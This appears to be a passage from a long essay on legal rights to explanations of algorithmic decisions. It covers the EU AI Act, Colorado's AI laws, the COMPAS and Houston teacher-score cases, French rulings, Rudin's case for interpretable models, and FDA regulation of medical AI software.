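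On their reading, an explanation under Article 86 should name only factors that influenced the output and shouldn't leave out any that did. It should be stable, which means that similar cases get similar explanations, and it should be short. They treat resistance to deliberate manipulation as a partial requirement and give it half weight. The score for Article 86 is then

*S* = ( *F* + *R* + *C* ) / 3,

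where *F* is the average of the two marks for faithfulness, *R* is the weighted average of the marks for stability and resistance to manipulation, and *C* is the mark for brevity. Each is divided by five so that the result lies between 0 and 1. For SHAP, *F* is 1.0 because it got full marks for faithfulness. It got four out of five for both parts of *R* and three for brevity, so its total is (1.0 + 0.8 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.80.

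| Method | What it produces | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Shares of credit or blame | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | Short if-then rules | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| DiCE | Counterfactuals | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | A simple local model | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP ranks first of the ten. DiCE, which searches for counterfactuals, loses most of its marks because it can give different answers each time it runs. That is a fair criticism of counterfactual explanations, which the CJEU suggested might be enough under the GDPR.

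But SHAP's lead depends on its perfect marks for faithfulness, which are hard to accept given its trouble with correlated inputs and comparison groups. If SHAP scored three out of five on both parts of faithfulness, its total would drop to 0.67, level with DiCE and just behind Anchors. Sovrano and colleagues checked that their ranking held when the legal weights changed, but they didn't vary the marks. They warn that a high score doesn't prove a method complies with the Act. Their list of required properties seems more useful than the ranking, because a regulator could turn it into tests that companies must run on their own models.

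### What consumer groups want

BEUC wants the EU to publish guidelines on Article 86 that explain how the article fits with the GDPR and other laws, so that people don't get contradictory answers. It says the guidelines should also link the explanation to the right to complain to a national authority under Article 85, and set out a process in which a person first asks for an explanation and then complains if it suggests a breach. BEUC also wants companies to give explanations without waiting for a request. If a company thinks it doesn't owe one, it should have to say why within a short, fixed period.

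The last demand addresses a gap in Article 86, which sets no deadline. The demand for automatic explanations is harder to meet through guidelines, because the article gives people a right to "obtain" an explanation and doesn't clearly oblige companies to volunteer one. BEUC accepts that the EU may have to change the law if guidelines aren't enough.

The link to complaints would extend the article furthest. BEUC thinks an explanation should help people discover whether a company used biased data or failed to validate its system. An applicant can't judge that from the main elements of her own rejection, and few people could make use of the company's validation report. It would make more sense for her to take a suspicious explanation to the authority, which can demand that report. But in the summer of 2026 several member states still hadn't appointed an authority, according to the Future of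 Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

### How Colorado changed its mind

In May 2024, Colorado passed its first law on AI decisions, Senate Bill 24-205, which resembled the EU's approach. Developers and deployers of high-risk systems had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, which included unlawful differences in effect as well as treatment. Most deployers also had to run a risk management program, assess each system's impact at least once a year and tell the attorney general if they found discrimination.

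The 2024 law also required a deployer that made an adverse decision to state the principal reasons for it, how and how much the AI system had contributed, and what kinds of data the system had used. The person affected could correct wrong data and appeal the decision, with human review if technically feasible.

Colorado legislators postponed the state's 2024 AI law and then voted to replace it. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed *Senate Bill 26-189*, which applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. The new law imposes no duty of care and requires no risk management program or impact assessments. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had sued over the 2024 law, but any challenge to the duty of care now concerns a provision the legislature has discarded.

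The new law covers technology that "materially influences" a decision about a person's access to education, work, housing, credit, insurance, health care or public services. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by scoring or ranking people. As in the EU, a decision can still be covered when a recruiter makes the final choice. The law has large exceptions. Most health-care organisations covered by federal privacy law are exempt except when they act as employers, and fraud prevention doesn't count as a covered decision.

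### Disclosure and review under the new law

A Colorado deployer must give notice that it uses such technology, and a prominent public notice is enough. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to send that person a plain-language description of the decision and the technology's role in it. The deployer must also explain how to request more information, including the system's name, version number and developer, and the types and sources of personal data used.

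The 2026 law no longer uses the phrase "principal reasons". It requires the company to describe the decision, and "we decided not to interview you, and a scoring tool helped us select candidates" might be enough. The attorney general could demand more in the rules the office must adopt on these disclosures. The legislature wants the rules to give people "meaningful and understandable information", and they can set standards for how companies describe the technology's role. The office must take written comments, hold at least one public hearing and adopt the rules by 1 January 2027. The law takes effect that day, so companies may have very little time to adapt to the final version.

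A deployer can also withhold trade secrets, provided it tells the person that it has withheld something. Colorado's law has no equivalent of the GDPR procedure in which an authority or court inspects the secret. It also doesn't let individuals sue over violations, so an applicant who doubts a trade secret claim can only complain to the attorney general.

After an adverse decision, the person affected can ask how to correct inaccurate personal data, although the company doesn't have to correct opinions, predictions or scores. She can also ask for "meaningful human review". The law requires the reviewer to have training and the authority to overturn the decision. He must look at the available relevant primary evidence and must not simply default to the system's output. He also needs enough information to understand the system's purpose, its main limitations, the categories of input and the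 principal factors behind the output.

This is a much better definition than the British phrase "no meaningful human involvement", because it rules out a reviewer who glances at a score and clicks "confirm". The reviewer must also be able to understand the principal factors behind the applicant's score, but nothing in the statute requires him to tell her what they were.

The company only has to offer a review "to the extent commercially reasonable", and the law doesn't define that phrase. Suppose an employer rejects 4,900 people for one opening and a tenth of them ask for a review. At 20 minutes each, the reviews would take about 163 hours, or four weeks of one person's time. The employer might well call that unreasonable. A landlord with three rejected applicants would find that harder to argue. The attorney general must adopt rules on this part of the law, and a few worked examples like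 these would help companies more than another general phrase.

California's rules fall in between. Businesses that already use automated decision tools must comply with its privacy agency's rules by 1 January 2027. A person can ask for information about the tool's logic, its output about her and how the business used that output. The business must also assess the privacy risks beforehand. But the rules apply only when the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They would not cover a hiring decision if the recruiter knows how to interpret the tool's score, considers other information and can overrule the score. This gives employers an incentive to add a human reviewer, and Sargeant worries about the same incentive in Britain.

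### One rejected job applicant

A woman applies for a job as a payroll clerk. The employer uses screening software from an outside vendor, which scores her 41 out of 100. A recruiter looks at her file, gives weight to the score and rejects her. Neither of them knows that the software failed to read the most recent job on her résumé and treated her as unemployed for the past four years.

Suppose this happens in 2028, with software new enough for the AI Act to apply in full. The table compares what she could learn.

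| | EU AI Act | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the employer used AI | Yes, the employer must inform her | Yes, but a public notice is enough |
| What part the AI played | Yes, if she asks | Yes, within 30 days |
| Why the employer rejected her | The main elements of the decision, if she asks | A description of the decision, not necessarily the reasons |
| What data the software used | Only if it belongs in the explanation | Types and sources, if she asks |
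| Who made the software | Not necessarily | Yes, with the version number, if she asks |
| How accurate the software is | No | No |

European law gives her a better chance of finding the mistake herself. If the employer tells her that her lack of recent experience was a main element of the decision, she will know something is wrong. She can also use the GDPR to request the personal data the employer holds about her. But Article 86 doesn't entitle her to a new decision. She would have to persuade the employer to reconsider or find another law that requires it to.

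In Colorado she might learn only that the software used her "employment history", which she would have expected. If she gets a review, though, the reviewer has to consider the primary evidence, which should include her résumé, and would probably notice the missing job even if she had no idea it was the problem. For a mistake like this, a careful review can help as much as an explanation. But she has to ask for the review without knowing that anything went wrong, and the employer has to agree that it is commercially reasonable.

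She would not learn under either law whether the software was unfair to women in general. It might deduct points for any long gap in employment, which would hurt people who had stopped work to look after children. The employer could still truthfully tell her that it wanted recent experience.

### Explanation with and without testing

The two laws differ most in how they deal with unfairness to a whole group. Once the postponed rules apply, EU developers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, examine their training data for bias, and test and document accuracy before they sell the software. The vendor in the example would have to look for problems like the penalty for career gaps even if no applicant complained. In Colorado the vendor only has to tell the employer about limitations and risks it knows of. The new law doesn't require it to look for others, so a vendor that never tests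 for bias will have less to disclose than one that does.

Supporters of the Colorado design can point out that discrimination remains illegal. The 2026 law bars companies from using automation as an excuse and divides liability between developer and deployer according to fault. It also voids contract terms that would make one pay for the other's discrimination. A vendor that might have to pay damages has a reason to test its software without a legislature telling it how. Annual impact assessments also cost money, and a company can complete them without learning anything.

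That argument relies on someone bringing a case. The payroll clerk has little reason to suspect discrimination, and the law no longer requires anyone to produce the evidence she would need. Companies must keep records for three years, but only those needed to show that they complied with the new law, such as version numbers and changelogs. The law doesn't list results by sex or race among them. Only the attorney general can enforce the disclosure rules, and until 2030 the office must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation first. The legislature provided $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take less than half of one employee's time.

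The EU's design has the opposite weakness: it requires so much that the EU has already had to delay it. The testing duties depend on standards that weren't finished in time, and Article 111(2) will exempt many older systems even after those duties take effect. An applicant in Denver will be entitled to a disclosure in January 2027, while one in Vienna whose recruiter read the score may wait years for hers. Employers in the EU may also pay for extensive documentation and still be unable to tell an applicant why she got 41 points.

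On balance, the EU's combination of explanation and testing is better because an explanation could reveal the missing job, while testing could reveal the penalty for career gaps. But each law would improve by borrowing from the other. The EU could copy Colorado's 30-day deadline and its definition of human review. Colorado could restore the duty to state principal reasons. This should cost employers little, because they already need to know the principal factors behind a score to brief a reviewer. Restoring the testing duties would cost more, and Colorado's legislators have just decided against it.

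## Courts and public agencies: secret scores and the duty to give reasons

The AI Act and Colorado's law cover some government decisions, but people who deal with the state also have older protections. The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids states from taking anyone's life, liberty or property without "due process of law", which generally means a fair chance to hear the case against you and answer it. Between 2016 and 2018, two American courts and France's Constitutional Council considered whether a government can treat people fairly while relying on a score or algorithm those people can't examine, and each gave a different answer.

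### A secret risk score at sentencing

Wisconsin prosecutors said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, and charged him with five offenses. He denied taking part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report that included Loomis's scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS gives scores from one to ten for three kinds of risk, and Loomis scored high on all three. The judge told him so, ruled out probation and sentenced him to six years, according to *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing* in Today's General Counsel.

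Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, and his appeal reached the Wisconsin Supreme Court in *State v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). He argued that judges must sentence people on accurate information, and that he couldn't check his scores because COMPAS's developer, Northpointe, treated its method as a trade secret. His expert witness had testified that the judge didn't know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

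The court rejected his claim. It pointed out that Loomis had seen the same report as the judge, unlike defendants in earlier cases who had won because a judge relied on information withheld from them. The report listed 21 questions and their answers, such as his number of arrests (12). He could correct a wrong answer or argue that other facts made the scores misleading.

This deals with only some of what can go wrong. Loomis could check the answers, but not what COMPAS did with them. If the software gave far too much weight to his 12 arrests, he would see a correct answer and a high score but couldn't tell that the weighting was wrong.

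The court did limit how judges may use the scores. A judge may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and they can't be the deciding factor in whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any report containing COMPAS scores must warn that the developer has kept its method secret, that the scores describe groups, not individuals, and that nobody has validated the tool on Wisconsin's population. It must also say that researchers have questioned in some studies whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high risk, and that its makers didn't develop it for sentencing.

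These limits are hard to apply. A judge may consider the score when asking whether an offender can safely stay in the community, but not when deciding whether to send him to prison, and those are often the same question. The warnings call for caution but don't specify how far to discount a score of eight. In Loomis's case, the sentencing judge had listed "the risk assessment tools" among his reasons for ruling out probation. The judge later said he would have imposed the same sentence without them, and the higher court concluded that he had given the scores "little or no weight".

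The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in 2017. *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, published by equivant, the company that now sells COMPAS, presents the ruling as an endorsement of the tool's use in sentencing. *Algorithmic Injustice*, an article on the University of North Carolina's law journals site, argues that the court failed to protect defendants' rights. The critics have the better argument, because a defendant can rarely show that a secret score changed the sentence if the judge can say afterward that it didn't.

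The problem in this case was secrecy. Experts designed COMPAS from surveys, without machine learning. Its documentation indicates that people could understand the model if the company published it, according to the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018).

### Teachers who couldn't check their scores

From 2011 to 2015 the Houston school district rated teachers partly with EVAAS, software licensed from SAS. EVAAS compares the progress of a teacher's students on standardized tests with the Texas average. It divides the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, and uses the resulting score to sort teachers into five ratings. If a teacher's students fall 4.02 points short of the average and the standard error is 2, she scores −2.01 and gets the lowest rating. A shortfall of 3.98 points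 would give her a score of −1.99 and the next rating up, although the teachers' expert saw no meaningful difference between such scores.

She could lose her job because of the rating. The district made low scores a ground for not renewing contracts and aimed to keep no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective. It fell well short of that goal, but 20 to 25 per cent of those teachers left in each of three school years.

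The teachers' union and several teachers sued. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas let their main due-process claim go forward in its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017). SAS kept its algorithms secret from both the district and the teachers, and the district didn't check the scores it received. The district admitted that teachers couldn't reproduce their scores from the information they had. The teachers' expert couldn't reproduce them either, despite seeing much more of the code than any teacher could.

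The district also acknowledged that scores could contain mistakes, but it wouldn't correct them promptly. It would have to pay to rerun the analysis for every teacher, and fixing one score could change all the others. The judge concluded that a teacher would need the data behind everybody's scores to verify her own.

The closest precedent involved two air traffic controllers who were fired after a laboratory found traces of cocaine in their urine. An appeals court overturned the dismissals because the samples no longer existed, so the men couldn't have them retested. The Houston judge held that teachers likewise needed a chance to test the evidence against them. When the district objected that this would destroy SAS's trade secrets, the judge replied that the proper remedy for a policy of firing people based on secret scores was to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact".

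The teachers lost their other claims. They argued that EVAAS was too unreliable to be a rational way of judging teachers, but the Constitution lets governments use imprecise methods, and one of their own experts had agreed that the scores were correlated with teachers' effect on test results. The successful claim was also narrow. By an "accurate" score the judge meant one that SAS had calculated correctly by its own method, and he treated whether it measured good teaching as a separate question. Under this ruling, a teacher could confirm that her score of −2.01 was calculated correctly and still not know what she had done wrong in the classroom.

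The case never went to trial. In October 2017 the district agreed to pay $237,000 of the union's legal fees, according to American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017). *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release from the national teachers' union AFT, reports that the district also promised not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores that they couldn't independently test or challenge. The district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016.

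Loomis lost and the teachers won partly because of how much each score counted. The Houston judge noted that COMPAS had not been decisive in Wisconsin. The district said EVAAS was also just one factor, but he didn't believe this because the district had instructed managers in its own policies to remove teachers with low scores. Complexity was also a bigger problem in Houston. If SAS had published its code, an expert could have examined the method, but a teacher would still have needed test results for students across the state to check her score.

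### The French rule on algorithms that agencies can't explain

In 2018 France amended its data protection law to fit the GDPR and allowed public agencies to make some decisions about individuals by algorithm alone. Paula Forteza, the member of parliament responsible for the bill, added a condition in *Amendement n° CL237* (2018) that an agency must understand its system, and any changes to it, well enough to explain to the person affected "in detail and in an intelligible form" how the system handled their case.

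A group of senators challenged the law before the Constitutional Council, which can strike down a bill before it takes effect. They argued that agencies would give up their duty to judge each case, and that a self-learning algorithm could rewrite its own rules until nobody knew which rules the state was applying.

The Council upheld this part of the law on 12 June 2018 (decision 2018-765 DC), but only because of its safeguards. The agency must say that it used an algorithm and, on request, describe how the algorithm works. The person affected can appeal, and the agency can't decide the appeal by algorithm alone. The algorithm must not process sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. The Council also set two limits on which systems an agency can use.

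A housing office can't let software decide alone who gets a flat if describing how the software works would reveal a protected secret. This would rule out a product sold on the terms SAS offered Houston. The office also can't rely solely on a model that rewrites its own rules as new cases arrive, unless staff control and approve the changes. A neural network that stays fixed after training would pass this test, but the office would still have to explain in detail how the network treated each applicant, which it might be unable to do.

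The French approach covers both secrecy and complexity, and it puts the burden on the agency. An agency that can't explain its system has to involve an official in the decision. But that official could be the kind of token reviewer that Sargeant fears in Britain.

A later case about university admissions showed how much staff involvement can matter. A students' union wanted to see the algorithms that universities used to sort applications, but Parliament had restricted access to protect the confidentiality of admissions staff's deliberations. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020* (2020) explains that the Council upheld the restriction with one reservation: each university must publish its criteria after the admissions round and say how far it used algorithms to apply them. A rejected applicant can therefore learn that mathematics grades counted,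 but not necessarily how many points hers were worth.

### Rudin's proposal

These rulings concern how a government may use an opaque system it already has, but Rudin asks why it should use one at all. She proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. She also proposes a weaker rule, under which an organisation that introduces a black box would have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Buyers could then see how much accuracy they gain by giving up an interpretable model, and sellers would have to try building one.

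Rudin thinks that adding an explanation to a black box is a poor substitute. If a post-hoc explanation agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong in one case out of ten, and a defendant can't tell whether his case is one of them. It may also give the wrong reason for a correct prediction. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica built a simpler model to imitate COMPAS, found that race helped to predict its scores, and accused it of racial bias. Rudin argues that COMPAS may not use race at all, since age and criminal history are correlated with race and could produce the same pattern. The pattern could still be harmful, but a judge who wants to correct it needs to know which factor caused it.

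Opacity also makes it harder to combine a score with other facts. COMPAS scores don't account for how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. Errors are also harder to find. By her count, COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. If each of 130 answers has a 1 per cent chance of a typing error, about 73 per cent of defendants will have at least one error in their file.

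### Three rules against COMPAS

Rudin's best-known example comes from a program called CORELS, which she and her colleagues developed. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, used it to predict which defendants in Broward County, Florida, would face a new criminal charge within two years. One of the lists it produced reads:

1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict that he will reoffend.
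2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offenses, predict reoffending.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offenses, predict reoffending.
4. Otherwise, predict no reoffending.

A 22-year-old man with two prior offenses is too old for the first rule, but the second one fits, so the list predicts that he will reoffend. His lawyer can see at once which facts mattered. If one of those offenses belongs to another man with the same name, correcting the record changes the prediction.

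| Defendant | Rule that applies | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Man, 22, two prior offenses | 2 | Will reoffend |
| Man, 22, one prior offense | 4 | Won't reoffend |
| Man, 45, four prior offenses | 3 | Will reoffend |
| Man, 19, no prior offenses | 1 | Will reoffend |
| Woman, 19, no prior offenses | 4 | Won't reoffend |

CORELS looks for the list with the lowest value of

*R* = *e* + λ*K*,

where *e* is the share of people the list gets wrong, *K* is the number of rules before the final "otherwise", and λ is the penalty for each rule. With λ at 0.005, an extra rule has to reduce errors by at least half a percentage point, or about 31 of the 6,217 people used to build each list. The program doesn't try every list. It works out the best score that any extension of a partial list could achieve, and drops the whole branch if that is worse than a list it already has. When it finishes, it has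 proved that no other list made from the same conditions scores better on those data. Such a proof would be useful under Rudin's proposal, because a regulator could tell whether a short list had failed or the developer just hadn't looked hard enough.

Angelino and colleagues tested the method on 6,907 people who had received COMPAS scores. They divided the records into ten parts and, for each part, built a list on the other nine and tested it on that one. The ten lists were nearly identical, with small differences in the age bands. On average, the lists were right 66.5 per cent of the time, compared with 66.0 per cent for COMPAS if a medium or high score counts as a prediction of reoffending. The results varied by almost two points from one part to another, so the half-point difference means little.

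The comparison favored the rule lists, because CORELS learned from Broward County's own records and COMPAS didn't. It also reduced COMPAS's ten levels of risk to two. Neither method was very accurate, since a prediction that nobody would reoffend would have been right for the 54 per cent of these defendants who faced no new charge. Still, the result undermines the case for keeping COMPAS secret, because defendants couldn't check their scores and courts got no measurable gain in accuracy from the secrecy.

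### A readable rule can still be unjust

The fourth row of the table shows a serious problem, because the list uses age and sex to predict that a 19-year-old man who has never committed an offense will reoffend, while a woman with the same record gets the opposite prediction. Although none of the best lists used race, even when CORELS had the option, both the lists and COMPAS wrongly flagged black defendants much more often than white ones.

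Angelino and colleagues don't recommend using their lists to make policy. The lists don't identify causes, and they treat a false alarm as no worse than a missed offender, although a false alarm could put someone in jail.

Readability does make the injustice easier to challenge. Loomis also objected that COMPAS took his sex into account. Because the method was secret, the parties couldn't agree on how it did so. The court allowed the use of sex on the ground that it made the scores more accurate. If Wisconsin had used the rule list, everyone could have seen how sex affected the prediction, and the court could have gone straight to whether a state may treat a 19-year-old man as a likely criminal when it wouldn't treat a 19-year-old woman that way.

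### Does interpretability cost accuracy?

Another reply to Rudin is that recidivism is an easy case for her argument. The data fit in a table, a few columns carry most of the information, and the rest of the outcome may be close to unpredictable for any model. Rudin partly agrees. Her strongest claim is about structured data with meaningful features, such as age or number of arrests, and she accepts that interpretability is much harder to define for images. She adds that a readable model can improve accuracy over time. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset, but interpreting the results helped the team correct errors in the data, which improved predictions significantly.

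Newer research supports Rudin on tabular data, with some qualifications. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) modifies TabICL, a large neural network for such data, so that each prediction is a weighted average of the outcomes in known cases, with weights that people can inspect. Across 55 datasets, the best modified version was right 82.87 per cent of the time, compared with 83.33 per cent for the strongest version of TabICL. The difference wasn't statistically significant. If it were real, it would mean about 460 more mistakes in every 100,000 decisions, so a law based on Rudin's proposal would have to define how small a gap counts as equal performance.

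That model is also harder to understand than a rule list. A defendant could learn which past offenders the model compared him with, but a neural network determines who counts as similar, and it may be hard to say why.

*XNNTab* (2025) introduces another neural network designed to be interpretable. It roughly matched opaque models on several datasets and did slightly worse than two widely used opaque methods on one. It also beat older interpretable models on nearly every dataset, which suggests that choosing one of those simpler models meant losing some accuracy. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* found that a dataset's characteristics indicate which interpretable method will best predict quantities. They don't indicate which will best sort cases into categories, as courts do when they label someone high risk, so a developer may have to try several methods before concluding that none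 is good enough.

Rudin's stricter rule therefore seems reasonable for criminal risk scores and other decisions based on short tables of facts, where little or no accuracy is lost. Her reporting rule is safer for other uses because it would show how much accuracy is lost in each case, without assuming that none is.

### Why the state may owe reasons when a company doesn't

The moral case for giving a defendant reasons is unusually strong because he can't choose another court and the state can lock him up. A film service can use a model that nobody understands, since a bad recommendation only wastes an evening and the customer can cancel. The duty to give reasons also has legal grounds that apply specifically to government.

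Officials may use only the powers the law gives them, and only for the purposes it allows. A company deciding which film to promote has no such limits on its purposes. Unless officials give their reasons, a higher court can't easily tell whether they stayed within those limits. In Wisconsin, a judge makes an error by imposing a criminal sentence without "an explained judicial reasoning process".

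Accuracy also can't justify punishment by itself. The Wisconsin Supreme Court listed deterrence, rehabilitation, retribution and keeping offenders away from the public as the aims of sentencing, and a risk score doesn't measure what someone deserves for a crime he has already committed. Even a perfect prediction that Loomis would steal another car wouldn't show that six years was a fair sentence for this crime. Validation can show that a score predicts well, but the judge still has to explain why the prediction should affect the sentence.

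The best argument against requiring explanations is that people's liberty also depends on accuracy. Suppose an opaque model would let judges release 100 more defendants out of every 10,000 without any increase in crime. Requiring a readable model would keep those 100 people in jail so that everyone could have an explanation. The Florida results suggest that courts don't currently face this choice. If they did, the state could let an opaque score count in favor of release but never as a reason for detention. The Wisconsin court already approves of using COMPAS to divert low-risk offenders from prison. Under this compromise, a defendant who wasn't released would still have reason to ask why his score was too high.

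The distinction between government and private companies is also imperfect. The Houston teachers won because most of them had public contracts that counted as property under the Constitution. A private school could have used the same scores without facing that claim, and its teachers would have lost just as much. Some private services, such as credit, are nearly as hard to avoid as the state. The case for requiring reasons is clearest for government, but lawmakers can have good grounds to extend the duty further, as Congress did for lenders.

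### The British inquiry and a comparison of three legal systems

In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of British MPs and peers, called for an AI Bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses of AI. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) describes existing law as "patchy and confused". The committee heard evidence about systems that profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and others that flag workers for discipline without reasonable cause. It argues that harm is more likely when nobody can tell why a system produced a result and people don't know that an organisation used AI on them.

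The committee also objects that developers can pass their liability on to the organisations that use their systems. Houston shows why this matters, because the school district had to answer for scores that SAS wouldn't let it examine. Rijo (2026) reports in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI law* that the committee's 20 recommendations would require due diligence from developers as well as deployers. The government had until mid-November to respond.

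It is less clear that the proposals would give a prisoner reasons for his own risk rating. In the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the chair, Alex Sobel, says the aim is for people to know when AI plays a part in decisions about them and to have a way to seek redress. Loomis knew that the judge had his COMPAS scores and appealed to the state's highest court, but he never found out how the company had calculated the scores.

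Courts elsewhere are adopting AI for many tasks. *Comparing the right to an explanation of judicial AI by function* (Metikoš, Iglesias Keller and colleagues, 2026) examines what litigants in the EU, Brazil and China can learn about these systems. It classifies the systems by what they do, from minor support to work that can affect the result of a case. A program that schedules hearings needs much less explanation than one that assesses evidence.

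They find that general standards of fair procedure in all three places could support a right to an explanation, but don't define what that right covers. Data protection and AI laws are more explicit, but they often leave out the functions that affect litigants most and give little guidance on what an explanation must contain. A defendant with a secret risk score might therefore have to argue in court, as Loomis did, that his right to a fair hearing includes a right to know how the score was produced.

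## Medical AI: approval on tested performance

Defendants can raise these questions in court, but a patient gets no hearing before a hospital uses software to read her X-ray. In the United States, her main protection is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell medical devices. The FDA asks the makers of most AI devices to show that their products work but doesn't require them to explain individual outputs. Some software is exempt from the device rules, but only if a doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendations.

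### Devices that nobody has to explain

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Most AI devices are in the middle class and reach the market through the 510(k) procedure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The maker must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on sale, judged by intended use, technology and performance in tests. The maker of a new kind of low- or moderate-risk device can ask for a "de novo" classification. High-risk devices need full premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence.

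In September 2026, DeepHealth obtained FDA 510(k) clearance for software that marks suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). The software runs on a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. A radiologist can examine the marked area herself, but the mark doesn't show why the software flagged it.

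The FDA's list of authorised AI devices had 1,614 entries after its update of 4 September 2026, and 76 per cent were in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). The total a year earlier was 1,451. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) reports that none of the devices uses generative AI. Most AI devices come through the 510(k) pathway, so the typical product on the list has passed a comparison with an older one. This is a less demanding test than the randomized trials that a new drug normally has to pass.

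### Exempt if a doctor can check the basis

Congress created the other route in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act now excludes decision-support software from the definition of a device if it meets four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyze medical images, or signals and patterns from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
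3. It supports or makes recommendations to health professionals. Software that advises patients directly is a device.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on it when she decides about a patient.

The FDA explains how it reads these conditions in guidance that Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces. The table is based on its examples.

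| Software | Does the FDA enforce its device rules? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finds abnormalities on a scan | Yes | It analyzes a medical image |
| Predicts future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | No, if the doctor can review the basis | A single risk score is appropriate here |
| Predicts heart trouble in the next 24 hours from the same data | Yes | The doctor has too little time to review the basis |
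| Suggests follow-up after a mammogram without disclosing its key variables | Yes | The doctor can't review the basis |

For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that the maker identify the software's purpose and inputs and describe in plain language how it developed and tested the algorithm. The output should also give the doctor relevant facts about the patient and point out missing or unexpected data. The FDA also considers it helpful for the doctor to see how the logic applied to that patient.

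The mammogram program shows how strict this requirement can be. It reads a woman's medical record, including the written report on her latest mammogram, and lists follow-up options. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and give a summary of its performance. It still fails because the doctor can't tell what information it took from the record, which variables influenced the recommendation, or whether the developers tested it on separate cases with a suitable mix of patients. The FDA can still allow the program, but the maker has to take it through the device route, where good test results may be enough.

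In effect, a maker can sell software if doctors can check its recommendations themselves or if the FDA has checked the product. The weakness is that a company that considers its software exempt can start selling it without first proving to the FDA that doctors can review the recommendations. The FDA says some developers may need to test this with users. At a town hall in March 2026, recorded in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said the agency had no specific recommendations on what kind of testing would be sufficient.

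Doctors may also fail to use the information they have. The FDA warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions, and notes that it gets worse when people must act quickly. This is why the agency treats an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, as a medical device however well the software explains itself.

### What changed in 2026

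The guidance in force is dated 29 January 2026. It replaced the FDA's 6 January revision to make a minor correction. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) page lists the January 2026 guidance as final.

The four conditions are in the statute, so the FDA couldn't change them, but it now applies them more leniently. The FDA reads the third condition as excluding software that gives only one recommendation or risk score. But it has said it won't enforce the device rules against such software if only one answer is clinically appropriate and the product meets the other conditions. It also stopped considering time pressure under the third condition, though it still considers it under the fourth. Carey reports in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* that Bill Lotter, a researcher at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, said the new guidance reverses the FDA's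 2022 position on two uses.

These changes make the fourth condition more important. A doctor who gets a single score, rather than a list of five options to compare, can only accept or question it, and she needs to know its basis to question it sensibly. But the FDA doesn't insist on a simple model. At the town hall, its official said that software built on a large language model could qualify if it gave professionals enough information to review the recommendation independently.

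### London's argument for accuracy

The philosopher Alex John London made an influential case in 2019 for judging medical AI by its results. His premise is that doctors often don't know why their treatments work. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it relieved pain, and researchers still can't explain why lithium stabilizes mood. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* (2023), which argues that physicians should avoid straightforward uses of opaque AI, treats London's argument as the best objection to its position.

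London's second premise is that in medicine, a careful test is usually more trustworthy than a theory about why something should work. Surgeons used to perform radical mastectomies because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed the theory was false. Researchers also had reasons to expect high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but they stopped a large trial early because people taking the supplements developed more cancer and died more often.

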